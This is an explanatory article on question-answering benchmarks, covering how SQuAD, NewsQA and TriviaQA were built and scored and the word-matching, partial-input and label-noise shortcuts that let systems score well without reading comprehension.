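# Multi-hop and open-domain question-answering benchmarks and what they measure about comprehension: NewsQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA

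## What a reading test for machines consists of

Reading comprehension benchmarks are collections of questions that researchers use to measure how well a computer system can read. The system answers the questions, and a program compares its answers with a key and averages the results into a score. NewsQA (2016), TriviaQA (2017), HotpotQA (2018) and 2WikiMultihopQA (2020) are four large benchmarks, all in English and all still in wide use. The last two focus on multi-hop questions, which are meant to require facts from two or more passages. For example, a reader asked where a film's director was born may have to find the director's name in one passage and the birthplace in another.

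A high score suggests that the system understood what it read, but it may have used a shortcut, which is any way of reaching the right answer without the reading or reasoning the question should test, such as matching words or remembering the fact from training. How easily shortcuts work on a benchmark depends a good deal on who wrote its questions and what they were looking at when they wrote them.

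### The parts of a test

Each item in a reading test has a question, an answer key and some evidence, the text that should supply the answer. The same marking rule is used for every item and gives a numerical score to an answer by comparing it with the key. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) shows an encyclopedia paragraph about rain and snow with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" One sentence describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity", and the key is "gravity". This key is an answer span, meaning one or more consecutive words that someone has marked in the evidence.

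In the reading comprehension setting, a system receives the question together with the paragraph. In the open-domain setting, it receives only the question and must find the text itself. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "What is solid CO2 commonly called?" To answer this from all of Wikipedia, a system must first find an article that mentions frozen carbon dioxide and then pick out "dry ice". *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) describes a system, DrQA, that does these steps separately. A retriever scores articles by the words and word pairs they share with the question, giving more weight to rare ones, and a neural network called the reader then marks a span in the few highest-scoring articles. A wrong answer may come from either part, so an open-domain score measures searching and reading together.

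Some questions can be answered only when the reader is given the passage they were written about. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) quotes one question from its dataset, "When were the findings published?", that has a clear answer if the reader has the right news story but none otherwise.

### Fill-in-the-blank questions and SQuAD

Neural networks need many examples to learn from, and in 2015 nobody had a large set of reading questions. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, produced one without human question writers. The CNN and Daily Mail websites published bullet-point summaries with their articles, so a program could delete one name from a bullet point and ask for the missing name. One item reads "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the article identifies the producer as Oisin Tymon.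 About 313,000 articles yielded roughly a million such items.

Blanks of this kind, such as "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", are often easy to fill without the article. Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every name with a code such as "ent193" and reshuffled the codes each time an item came up, so that a system could not use what it remembered about the people involved. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) agrees that a system should work from the passage and not from world knowledge. But Hermann and colleagues' conclusion that a score on their data "truly measures reading comprehension capability" was too strong. By their own count, an average CNN article contained about 26 names, yet the most frequent one was the right answer 30.5% of the time, so a program that only counted names would do far better than chance.

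SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, again used questions written by people. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and showed them to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. A worker had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answers. In total, the workers wrote 107,785 questions. The researchers told them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting in the interface.

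Even so, the SQuAD workers could see the answering sentence as they wrote, and they reused some of its words in their questions. To measure this overlap, Trischler and colleagues wrote a program that scored each sentence of the evidence by the words it shared with the question, giving rare words more weight, and picked the sentence with the highest score. It found the sentence containing the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD questions, but for only 35.4% of NewsQA questions, whose writers never saw the article. Part of the gap arises because SQuAD's paragraphs are shorter, which leaves fewer sentences to choose from. When Trischler and colleagues joined neighbouring SQuAD paragraphs into longer texts, accuracy fell but stayed well above the NewsQA figure at similar lengths. A single extra shared word can be enough to pick out the right sentence. In the paragraph used for the question about precipitation,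 three sentences contain the word "precipitation", but only the first also contains a form of "fall".

A system can find the right sentence without finding the answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a simple statistical classifier that chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time but scored far below people, because it often marked the wrong words within the sentence. Not all the questions closely copied the passage's wording. In a sample of 192, a third replaced important words with synonyms, and 13.6% required the reader to combine sentences.

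Later benchmark builders wanted to improve on SQuAD's design. For NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues hid the article from the question writers. For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues took existing trivia questions and then looked for evidence. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, objected that a reader could answer most SQuAD questions by matching them with a single sentence, so they asked their workers for questions about two paragraphs at once. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, were reacting more to HotpotQA than to SQuAD. For their dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, they used a program to write questions by filling templates with facts from a database.

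### Exact match and F1

The SQuAD paper also set the marking rules that the later datasets took over. Both rules ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer is then identical to the key and 0 if it is not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the words in the answer that also occur in the key, with recall R, the share of the words in the key that also occur in the answer:

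F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose the key is "1996" and a system answers "in 1996". One of the two words in the answer is in the key, so precision is P = 1/2. The only word in the key is in the answer, so recall is R = 1. F1 is therefore (2 × 1/2 × 1) / (1/2 + 1) = 2/3, or about 0.67, while EM is 0. Trischler and colleagues give an F1 of 0.5 for this pair, but 0.5 is the precision. If a question has several accepted answers, the system gets its highest score against any of them. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

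People also lose marks under these rules. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers on SQuAD against those of the others, people reached 86.8 F1 but only 77.0 EM, mostly because they disagreed about how many words to highlight.

### A definition of comprehension that an experiment can check

EM and F1 compare strings, so drawing conclusions about comprehension from them requires a testable definition of comprehension. A workable definition is that a system comprehends a text, with respect to a given question, if its answer depends on the text through the facts the question asks about.

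Suppose a news story reports that some findings came out on Thursday, and a system correctly answers "Thursday". If it remembers the event from its training data, it will give the same answer when someone edits the story to say Tuesday, so it fails the first half of the definition. If it returns the only weekday in the story, it will pass that check. But once the story also mentions that the funding ran out on Monday, it won't be able to tell which day is right, because it never connected the day with the publication. The definition is deliberately narrow and doesn't address whether anything inside the system resembles human understanding.

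*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argues that the whole field chooses its test questions the wrong way. Test builders look for hard questions, when they should first write down what a reader of the text needs to understand. The paper compares this to training as a sprinter by copying whichever gym exercises look difficult. NewsQA's question writers had little guidance beyond keeping the answers short. TriviaQA's questions come from trivia writers, who skip whatever people find obvious, and the documents were collected after the questions were written, so the questions cover only peripheral details of each document. On multi-hop questions, the paper argues that a practical application needs certain facts from a text, and that it doesn't matter whether a fact takes "zero inference steps or seven".

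"To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension" proposes listing in advance what a reader should understand from a short story: where things are, what happens when, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. It tests this with 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese students. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had scored 81.75% on RACE's own questions but scored 37% on the new ones. Guessing would give 15%, and two human volunteers averaged 96%. When an answer counted only if every differently worded version of the question was also answered correctly, XLNet scored 20% and the volunteers 93%.

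The experiment used only two stories and one old model, so its results should not be taken as a verdict on current systems. The wrong options also included words deliberately taken from near the relevant part of the passage, so some of XLNet's errors may reflect effective distractors more than a lack of understanding. The argument about coverage does not depend on the experiment. Even if a system answered every trivia question by actually reading the passage, its score would cover only the things trivia writers like to ask about. This problem is separate from the one about shortcuts and would remain if the shortcuts were removed.

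### Taking away the passage or the question

An easy way to look for shortcuts is to remove part of the input. Hermann and colleagues described the reading task as estimating p(a | c, q), the probability of an answer a given a text c and a question q. If a system does as well with only q or only c as it does with both, its score on the full task is no evidence that it read the text to answer the question.

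Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran this check on five benchmarks with neural networks of the time. For the passage-only condition, they shuffled the questions so each passage kept its correct answer but came with a random question. For the question-only condition, they randomised the passage. Where a system had to choose its answer from the passage, they supplied gibberish with the possible answers scattered through it. The figures below are F1 scores for SQuAD and percentages of correct answers for the rest.

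| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN, with coded names | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What, with real names | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |

In the Children's Book Test, a system is given twenty sentences of a story and fills a gap in the twenty-first. The network filled in verbs and prepositions slightly better without the story. Who-did-What consists of news items with a person's name missing, much like the CNN data, but it does not anonymize the names, and Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the networks had learned facts about particular people. bAbI is a set of twenty tasks with computer-generated toy stories. On fourteen of them, the network got more than half the answers right with shuffled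 questions, and on one it scored 60% with shuffled questions and 39% with the real ones.

SQuAD did very well on these tests, and Kaushik and Lipton praised its design. Yet a program that only compares words finds the right sentence for nearly four in five SQuAD questions. Removing the question or the passage doesn't reveal this shortcut, because comparing words requires both. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes the general point that trivial patterns can be visible only in the full input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) adds that success on partial input shows that a cue exists, not that models use it, so a system given the whole passage may still have read it.

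Multiple-choice tests are especially vulnerable to guessing without the passage, because the options give hints. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, trained one system on an enlarged version of RACE with the passages and another without them. The first got 86.8% right and the second 59.1%, with chance at 25%. Tests with span answers have no options to give such hints. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four small open models correctly answered only about 2 to 6% of SQuAD questions and about 3 to 9% of HotpotQA questions without the paragraph.

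Benchmark builders now use removal to check their own work. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, applied it to 4,340 newly written questions, and accuracy dropped sharply, as they had hoped. *OKBench* (2025) reports a human version, in which people who guessed before reading the article were right 10% of the time. Kaushik and Lipton did not test NewsQA or TriviaQA, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA were too new or did not yet exist. The shortcuts to look for in each of the four datasets depend largely on how its questions were produced.

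| Dataset | Year and source | Size | Who wrote the questions | What the writers saw | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 2016, Trischler and colleagues | 119,633 questions | Crowdworkers | Headline and summary points of an article | The full CNN article |
| TriviaQA | 2017, Joshi and colleagues | 95,956 questions | Trivia enthusiasts | No evidence | Web pages and Wikipedia articles, collected afterwards |
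| HotpotQA | 2018, Yang and colleagues | 112,779 questions | Crowdworkers | Two Wikipedia paragraphs | Wikipedia paragraphs, including the two the writers saw |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2020, Ho and colleagues | 192,606 questions | A program, from templates | Facts from the database Wikidata | Summaries of Wikipedia articles |

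## Questions written from headlines and answered from the full article: NewsQA

NewsQA's question writers, unlike SQuAD's, never saw the articles that were supposed to contain the answers. Trischler and colleagues at the Montreal AI company Maluuba then had other workers search the full articles for answers.

### Four stages of collection

The researchers downloaded 90,266 CNN stories with a script that Hermann and colleagues had written for their own dataset, then chose 12,744 at random. They put 90% of these articles into a training set and split the rest evenly between a development set and a test set.

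Next, crowdworkers read an article's headline and summary points and wrote up to three questions about it. The instructions included an example about Sarah Palin and John McCain. The summary's phrase "Sarah Palin from Alaska" answers one sample question, "Where is Palin from?", but a reader needs the article to answer another, "What was the meeting about?" The instructions allowed both kinds of question but ruled out "why" questions and most "how" questions because the answers would be long. As a result, NewsQA has little on causes, which Dunietz and colleagues count among the main things a reader should understand.

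Workers could still have turned a point in the summary into a question, as SQuAD's workers did with their paragraphs, so Trischler and colleagues rejected questions that shared many words with the summary. They did not compare questions with the article, because the workers had not seen it and could not copy its sentences. They also hoped that people who knew only part of a story would ask about what made them curious, and that some of these questions would have no answer in the article. They wanted systems to learn to recognise unanswerable questions.

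In the third stage, a second group of workers received the question and the full article. They could highlight an answer, report that the article did not contain one, or reject the question as nonsensical. An average of 2.73 people answered each question. For 43.2% of the questions, no two of them agreed. A third group then looked at the article and the competing answers for these questions, and either picked the best answer or rejected them all. After this step, at least two workers agreed on an answer for 86.0% of all questions.

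Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, shows one article with the workers' votes. The article reports that a court in India acquitted a businessman of killing a teenager, who was "one of 19 victims -- children and young women". One question is "What was the amount of children murdered?" Two of the three people who answered it found no answer in the article, and the other highlighted "19". In the third group, two of three voters chose "19", which became the accepted answer. That answer is wrong because the 19 victims include the young women.

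### The word-matching test

The program that looks for the answer sentence by counting shared words gives each word a weight, which Trischler and colleagues call its inverse sentence frequency (isf). If an article has N sentences and n(w) of them contain the word w, the usual form of the weight is

isf(w) = log(N / n(w))

A word that occurs in every sentence has a weight of zero, and a word that occurs in only one has the highest weight. The score of a sentence S for a question Q is the sum of the weights of the words they share:

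score(S, Q) = Σ isf(w), for every w in both S and Q

The program picks the sentence with the highest score. Take an invented article of three sentences and two questions about it.

| Sentence | "Who found the cracks in the bridge?" | "When will the bridge open?" |
|---|---|---|
| The council closed the bridge on Monday. | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Engineers had found cracks in the bridge. | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| The council expects to reopen it in a year. | 0.4 | 0 |

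All three sentences contain "the", so its weight is zero. "Bridge" and "in" each occur in two sentences and weigh log(3/2), or about 0.4. "Found" and "cracks" each occur in one and weigh log 3, or about 1.1. For the question about the cracks, the program picks the second sentence, which contains the answer. For the question about the opening, the sentence with the answer scores zero because it has "reopen" instead of "open" and "it" instead of "bridge". Someone looking at the second sentence could easily write the question about the cracks, while the question about the opening is more like what someone would ask after reading only the headline.

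On the real datasets, adjusting the scores for sentence length made almost no difference to the program's results, 79.4% for SQuAD (79.6% in the 2017 version of the paper) and 35.4% for NewsQA. To show the effect of article length, Trischler and colleagues give separate results for the SQuAD paragraphs they joined into longer texts:

| Text | Average number of sentences | Answer sentence found |
|---|---|---|
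| One SQuAD paragraph | 4.9 | 79.6% |
| Three paragraphs | 14.3 | 74.9% |
| Five paragraphs | 23.2 | 73.0% |
| Seven paragraphs | 31.8 | 72.3% |
| Nine paragraphs | 40.3 | 71.0% |
| One NewsQA article | 30.7 | 35.4% |

Given seven SQuAD paragraphs, which are about as long as a news article, the program still succeeds on 72.3% of the questions. By this measure, length accounts for about 7 points of the 44-point gap between the datasets.

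Hiding the article from the question writers may not explain all of the other 37 points. Neighbouring Wikipedia paragraphs tend to cover different subtopics, whereas a news story repeatedly mentions the same people and events, so more of its sentences share words with any question. This repetition also makes the scoring less reliable. In the story from India, the answer to "who was acquitted" is the businessman's name, which the workers highlighted in a sentence about his death sentence. Two sentences later, the article names him again and reports that the court "has acquitted" him. A word-matching program that chose the later sentence would have found the answer, but a test that accepts only the highlighted sentence would count it as a mistake.

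Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, ran a similar test but ignored word endings and very common words. The sentence most similar to the question contained the answer for 46.3% of NewsQA questions and 76.3% of SQuAD questions. The difference is smaller than in the original test but still large.

### Types of reasoning

Trischler and colleagues also read 1,000 questions from each dataset and labelled the reasoning each one required. If a question fitted two labels, they used the harder one.

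| Type | What the reader has to do | NewsQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Find the question's main words next to the answer | 32.7% | 39.8% |
| Paraphrasing | Recognise one sentence that says the same in other words | 27.0% | 34.3% |
| Inference | Work out the answer from incomplete information | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Synthesis | Combine several sentences | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguous or insufficient | Notice that there is no single answer | 6.4% | 5.4% |

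One example of synthesis in the paper is the question "Where is Brittanee Drexel from?" One sentence in the article mentions the mother of a student from Rochester, New York, and the next identifies this woman as Drexel's mother. An example of inference is "Who drew inspiration from presidents?" The article reports only that a man named Rudy Ruiz thinks presidents' lives can make them role models for students.

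Questions that require synthesis or inference make up 33.9% of the NewsQA sample, compared with 20.5% of the SQuAD sample. But about 60% of the sampled NewsQA questions can be answered from a single sentence that matches or paraphrases the question, including 32.7% that need only word matching.

The labels also don't show how many questions a word-matching program can handle. Only 39.8% of the SQuAD sample is labeled as word matching, yet the isf program finds the right sentence for almost twice as many questions. So for many SQuAD questions that a human judge labeled as paraphrase or harder, the few shared words were enough to find the sentence containing the answer. In NewsQA the two figures are close, at 32.7% and 35.4%.

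Neural networks of the time did much worse on NewsQA than on SQuAD. In the 2017 version of the paper, Trischler and colleagues report that FastQA, then one of the best systems on SQuAD, scored 78.9 F1 there and 56.1 on NewsQA, where four human testers averaged 69.4. Among types of reasoning, another network, match-LSTM, had the most trouble with inference and synthesis. Its scores on the two datasets were closest on word matching and furthest apart on synthesis. Trischler and colleagues suspected that the sentences a reader must combine lie further apart in a long article. If so, part of NewsQA's difficulty comes from the length of its articles rather than from how people wrote the questions.

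### Questions the article doesn't answer

People who can't see an article will sometimes ask about things it never mentions. For 9.5% of NewsQA questions, workers agreed that the article had no answer, and for another 4.5% they never reached agreement. One question in the labelled sample is "Whose mother is moving to the White House?" The article reports that Barack Obama's mother-in-law is moving in but never mentions his wife.

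NewsQA's unanswerable questions could be valuable because they arose as they do in ordinary life, when someone wants to know something and looks in a source that doesn't have the answer. A later version of SQuAD also has unanswerable questions, about 50,000 of them, but crowdworkers deliberately wrote those to look plausible.

But Trischler and colleagues left all of them out of their own experiments. They trained and tested systems only on the 102,841 questions with an agreed answer, dropped the other 16,800 or so, and described recognizing unanswerable questions as future work. A system tested this way can safely assume that the answer is in the article, so its score doesn't measure whether it can tell when information is missing. Testing that ability was one of the reasons for hiding the article from the question writers.

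Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, put the unanswerable questions back into NewsQA. They trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and it scored 60.1 F1, compared with 66.8 in earlier work. They attribute the drop to the unanswerable questions.

Anyone repeating this kind of experiment needs to choose the data files carefully. The original format, documented in Maluuba's code repository, records the share of workers who found no answer as a fraction, such as 0.25. The Hugging Face version stores this share as a whole number and shows 0 for the question about the number of murdered children, although two of the three original answerers found no answer.

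### Guessing from the first words of a question

Low lexical overlap stops a system from finding the answer sentence by matching words with the question, but other shortcuts may still work. In the invented article about the bridge, a program could use only the word "When" from "When will the bridge open?" and look for expressions of time. It would find only two, "on Monday" and "in a year", and would be right half the time if it picked one at random.

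Sugawara and colleagues measured how far the opening words of a question can take a system. They gave BiDAF, a neural network that had done very well on SQuAD, only the first few words of each question, and it achieved these F1 scores:

| Words supplied | NewsQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 56.4 | 77.2 |
| First four | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| First two | 30.3 | 25.0 |
| First one | 23.8 | 14.9 |

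When given four words of each question, BiDAF kept 79% of its NewsQA score but only 58% of its SQuAD score. This is partly because NewsQA questions are shorter, averaging 8 words against 12, so four words make up more of each question. Even so, hiding the article from question writers did not stop systems from guessing by the type of answer, and the instruction to write questions with short answers may have encouraged such guessing.

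Simple guessing works poorly on NewsQA. Sen and Saffari wrote a program that returned the first person in the text for "who", the first date for "when" and the first place for "where". It reached more than 40% of BERT's score on four of the five datasets they examined, all except NewsQA. BERT scored 13.4 F1 on NewsQA without seeing the question, its lowest score on the five datasets in that test. Sen and Saffari also trained BERT after replacing 90% of the answers in the training data with random strings from the same text. It still scored 32.1 on SQuAD's answerable questions, which suggests that some of them are trivially easy, but only 2.0 on NewsQA's.

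Shuffling the sentences of each article lowered BERT's NewsQA score from 60.1 to 48.2, a much larger drop than on SQuAD, where it fell from 75.6 to 70.5. Sen and Saffari think the drop was larger because NewsQA's texts are longer. BERT still kept most of its score, which shows that many questions don't depend on how the story fits together. This doesn't prove that BERT answered without understanding the text, since a reader can fully understand one sentence in a jumbled article and answer a question about it.

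Sugawara and colleagues combined their two tests to count the questions that BiDAF could not answer from the first two words and whose answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question. About 30% of NewsQA questions met both conditions, compared with about 16% of SQuAD questions. NewsQA is therefore a better test of comprehension than SQuAD, though at least one of these simple cues still helps to find the answer for about 70% of its questions.

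### NarrativeQA

*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017) applied the idea of hiding the text from question writers to whole books and film scripts. Workers read a Wikipedia plot summary, not the story, and wrote questions as if to test students who had read the story but not the summary. The dataset has 46,765 questions about 1,567 stories, according to *BookQA* (2019). *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021) puts the average length of a story at 62,000 words.

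Unlike NewsQA's question writers, these workers used the summary to write the answers as well, so they knew each question had one. Annotators judged all but 2.3% of the questions answerable. The answers are in the workers' own words and may not appear in the story, so highlighting a span is not enough. The summary also limits what people ask. *TVShowGuess* (2022), citing an earlier study with human readers, objects that most of the questions concern explicit plot events and need little common-sense reasoning.

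NarrativeQA has an easier version in which the system reads the same summary that the question writers saw. The summaries are nearly as long as NewsQA's articles (about 28 sentences against 30), so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much hiding the article affected NewsQA's questions. Sugawara and colleagues found the answer in the sentence most similar to the question for 52.6% of the questions about summaries, only six points more than for NewsQA. This figure is approximate because they had to guess which words in a summary corresponded to each free-form answer. Still, it suggests that hiding the article matters less than the comparison with SQuAD implies, and that much of NewsQA's low figure comes from the way stories are written.

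### NewsQA in recent work

Researchers now often use NewsQA alongside other datasets. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, used it with five others to study whether a model follows a text that contradicts what it learned in training. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, each question several times without the article and kept the questions it answered consistently. For NewsQA, 886 of the 1,260 answers they kept (70%) conflicted with the article, compared with 767 of 6,654 (12%) for TriviaQA. When the model was given the articles for those 886 NewsQA questions, it scored 60.3 out of 100 for giving the article's answer. The best method in the comparison scored 65.2.

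A conflict of this kind can come from an ambiguous question rather than from something false the model had learned. A question like "who was acquitted" has thousands of correct answers unless it specifies the trial. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests how well models search the web for recent news, excludes such questions by requiring that a person can understand each one without seeing the article.

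Answering questions about a single news story is no longer hard for current models, at least when they can choose from a list of answers. On the multiple-choice news questions of *OKBench*, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters got 91.6% right when given the article, and the much larger GPT-4o got 96.6%. These scores can't be compared directly with NewsQA scores, because NewsQA requires a system to highlight or write out the answer.

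Researchers must assemble NewsQA themselves. CNN keeps the rights to its articles, according to Microsoft Research's *NewsQA Dataset* page, so the download contains only questions and answers. Users have to fetch the stories separately and combine the two with Maluuba's code. Hugging Face lists the dataset under the permissive MIT licence, but the licence text there covers only the code. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large collection of tests that includes NewsQA, also leaves the download to each user for legal reasons.

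Despite these restrictions, anyone can download the CNN stories with the script from Hermann and colleagues. *ReCoRD* (2018), another reading test based on CNN and Daily Mail stories, used 22,000 newly collected articles for its development and test questions because its builders feared that people could cheat with the old ones.

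## Questions written before any evidence was collected: TriviaQA

TriviaQA's question writers were writing for human quiz players and had no article in mind, unlike NewsQA's, who had read a summary of the article that would have to answer their questions. Joshi and colleagues, of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, copied the trivia questions and their answers from the web, then used software to look for documents that might support each answer.

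### From quiz websites to evidence

The questions came from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Joshi and colleagues dropped questions of fewer than four words, which tended to be too simple or too vague, and searched Bing for each of the others, leaving out the answer so that it would not bias the results. From the top 50 results they removed the trivia sites and any page with "trivia", "question" or "answer" in its web address, since a copy of the quiz would reveal the answer. They then downloaded the top ten remaining pages and discarded PDFs and badly formatted files.

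The researchers also collected Wikipedia articles about the people, places and things that each question mentions. They found these articles with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to Wikipedia articles. For a question about the husband of the painter Lee Krasner, for example, the evidence includes the article on Krasner.

The last step dropped every document that did not contain the answer word for word. This left 95,956 of 110,495 questions and 662,659 of about 740,000 documents. The documents average 2,895 words, whereas a SQuAD paragraph has about 120.

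TriviaQA has a web part and a Wikipedia part, which define an item differently. In the web part, each pairing of a question with a page is a separate item, because web pages tend to repeat the same facts. In the Wikipedia part, each question is a single item that includes all of its articles (1.8 on average), because Wikipedia usually states a fact only once.

### Distant supervision

Joshi and colleagues relied on distant supervision, which means labelling data automatically, based on an assumption. They assumed that a document containing the answer string answers the question. Nobody marked where the answers were in these documents or checked that the documents answered the questions.

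One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture Aegean islands during the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. According to a passage in one evidence document, the campaign's failure inspired a novel of that name and then the film, so the assumption holds. But Joshi and colleagues also give a case where it fails, a sentence that only describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 British-American war film and names its director. That sentence contains the title but doesn't say what inspired the film, and the automatic rule doesn't distinguish it from the first passage.

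The same problem arises inside a document. Joshi and colleagues tested BiDAF, which is trained on the exact position of each answer. TriviaQA doesn't mark these positions, so they used the first place where the answer string occurred. Because BiDAF could not handle long texts, they also cut each document to its first 800 words and trained only on documents with the answer in the first 400.

Swayamdipta, Parikh and Kwiatkowski (2017), in *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades*, found that the answer occurs almost 15 times in an average document. Their example is the question "Which US artist married Lee Krasner in 1945?" In the excerpts they show from the article on Krasner, the answer, Jackson Pollock, first appears after about 950 words, in a sentence about her losing interest in a geometric style once their relationship began. The passage about their wedding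 in the summer of 1945 starts more than 4,000 words in. A network trained on the first mention would learn to answer a question about a marriage from a sentence about painting, and a network that reads only the first 800 words would not reach either passage.

When Sen and Saffari replaced 10% of the training answers with random strings, BERT lost less than a tenth of its score on the answerable questions in SQuAD and NewsQA. On TriviaQA it lost more than a fifth, falling from 46.8 to 36.6 F1. One possible reason is that many of TriviaQA's labels were already wrong, leaving little room for further errors.

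### Learning which mention to use

Several groups looked for better ways to train on these labels. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the question "Which British general was killed at Khartoum in 1885?" A short passage mentions General Gordon four times, but only one mention is in the clause about his death.

Their network gives every word i in the text a score s(i) for being the start of the answer. If A is the set of positions where the answer string starts, training minimises

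−log( Σ e^s(k), for k in A / Σ e^s(i), for every word i )

The fraction is the total probability that the network assigns to all the mentions. The network can reach the best possible value by putting all the probability on one mention, such as the one in the clause about Gordon's death.

Clark and Gardner's other change concerned long documents. A network can read a document one paragraph at a time and return the answer with the highest score anywhere, but scores from different paragraphs may not be comparable. If training turns the scores into probabilities separately for each paragraph, adding 10 to every score in a paragraph changes nothing. The solution was to divide by one total for all the paragraphs sampled from a document, including some without the answer. Here is an invented case with two candidates in each of two paragraphs:

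| Candidate | Score | Probability within its paragraph | Probability across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1, right answer | 4 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Paragraph 1, wrong answer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Paragraph 2, wrong answer | 6 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Paragraph 2, another wrong answer | 5 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

At test time the network would return the wrong answer, which has a score of 6, even though it seems well trained on paragraph 1 alone, where the right answer has a probability of 0.95. With a shared total, the right answer has a probability of only 0.09, and training will raise its score and lower the scores in paragraph 2.

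On the web part of TriviaQA, Clark and Gardner reached 71.3 F1, compared with 56.7 for the best earlier system. Only part of this gain came from handling the labels better. Their version of BiDAF, which trained on a randomly chosen mention of the answer, scored 56.9 on the development set, probably because they used all the training data. Summing over the mentions raised the score to 61.5. Choosing paragraphs by their similarity to the question and using a stronger network raised it to 66.0, and reading more paragraphs with shared totals raised it to 71.0.

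Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, saw a weakness in the summed objective. A network can satisfy it by spreading probability over several irrelevant mentions, although it has to choose one at test time. In their example, a document names Robert Schumann six times, and only the fourth mention identifies him as Clara Wieck's husband. Their method repeats two steps. The network picks the mention it currently considers most likely, and then trains as if that mention were the correct label. In the formula, the sum over mentions becomes a maximum:

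−log( max P(z), for every mention z of the answer )

An early wrong choice could reinforce itself, so they combined this objective with the summed one during training. On the Wikipedia part, a system based on BERT scored 64.9 F1 when it trained on the first mention, 65.5 with the sum and 67.1 with the new method. The first-mention rule scored only about two points lower than the new method, perhaps because answers tend to appear early in a text. *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter* (2020) also reports better results on TriviaQA after first training the network on SQuAD, which has cleaner labels because people marked the answers.

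These methods improve training but don't change how answers are scored. A system still gets full marks if it takes "Robert Schumann" from a sentence about a *Seinfeld* episode, one of the six in the example.

### The evidence audit and the human score

Joshi and colleagues checked how often the documents answer the questions by asking a human annotator to try 986 questions from the Wikipedia part and 1,345 from the web part. The annotator had to answer a question if its documents contained the minimum facts needed, and otherwise abstain. The evidence was sufficient for 79.7% of the Wikipedia questions and 75.4% of the web questions.

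The paper also uses these two percentages as its human scores, and compares them with about 40% for BiDAF. The annotator's answers matched the original ones for 79.6% and 75.3% of the questions, so nearly every answer was right when the evidence was sufficient. The missing 20 to 25 points are almost entirely abstentions. "Human performance" on TriviaQA therefore measures how often the documents contain enough evidence, and a system could beat it without reading better than a person, because systems can guess when the evidence is missing. For about a fifth of the Wikipedia questions, the evidence lacks the necessary facts, so a correct answer can't come from comprehending it.

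The trivia writers' answers are more reliable than the documents. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) reports that 97 of 100 TriviaQA answers were correct when checked manually against online sources.

Joshi and colleagues collected the questions their annotator answered correctly into a verified subset. Its test portion has 584 Wikipedia questions and 733 web questions. On this subset, they compared BiDAF with two simpler programs. One picked a random entity from those associated with a question's Wikipedia pages, excluding any named in the question. The other was a classifier that took phrases from sentences sharing at least one word with the question and ranked those that were also titles of Wikipedia articles. The table gives exact match scores on the test sets.

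| System | Evidence | All questions | Verified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entity | Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| Classifier | Wikipedia | 22.5 | 27.2 |
| BiDAF | Wikipedia | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Classifier | Web | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| BiDAF | Web | 40.7 | 49.5 |

All the systems did better on the verified questions, but only by 3 to 9 points. The annotator's score on this subset is 100% by construction, so on Wikipedia the gap between BiDAF and the human grows from 39 points to 55 when the bad evidence is removed.

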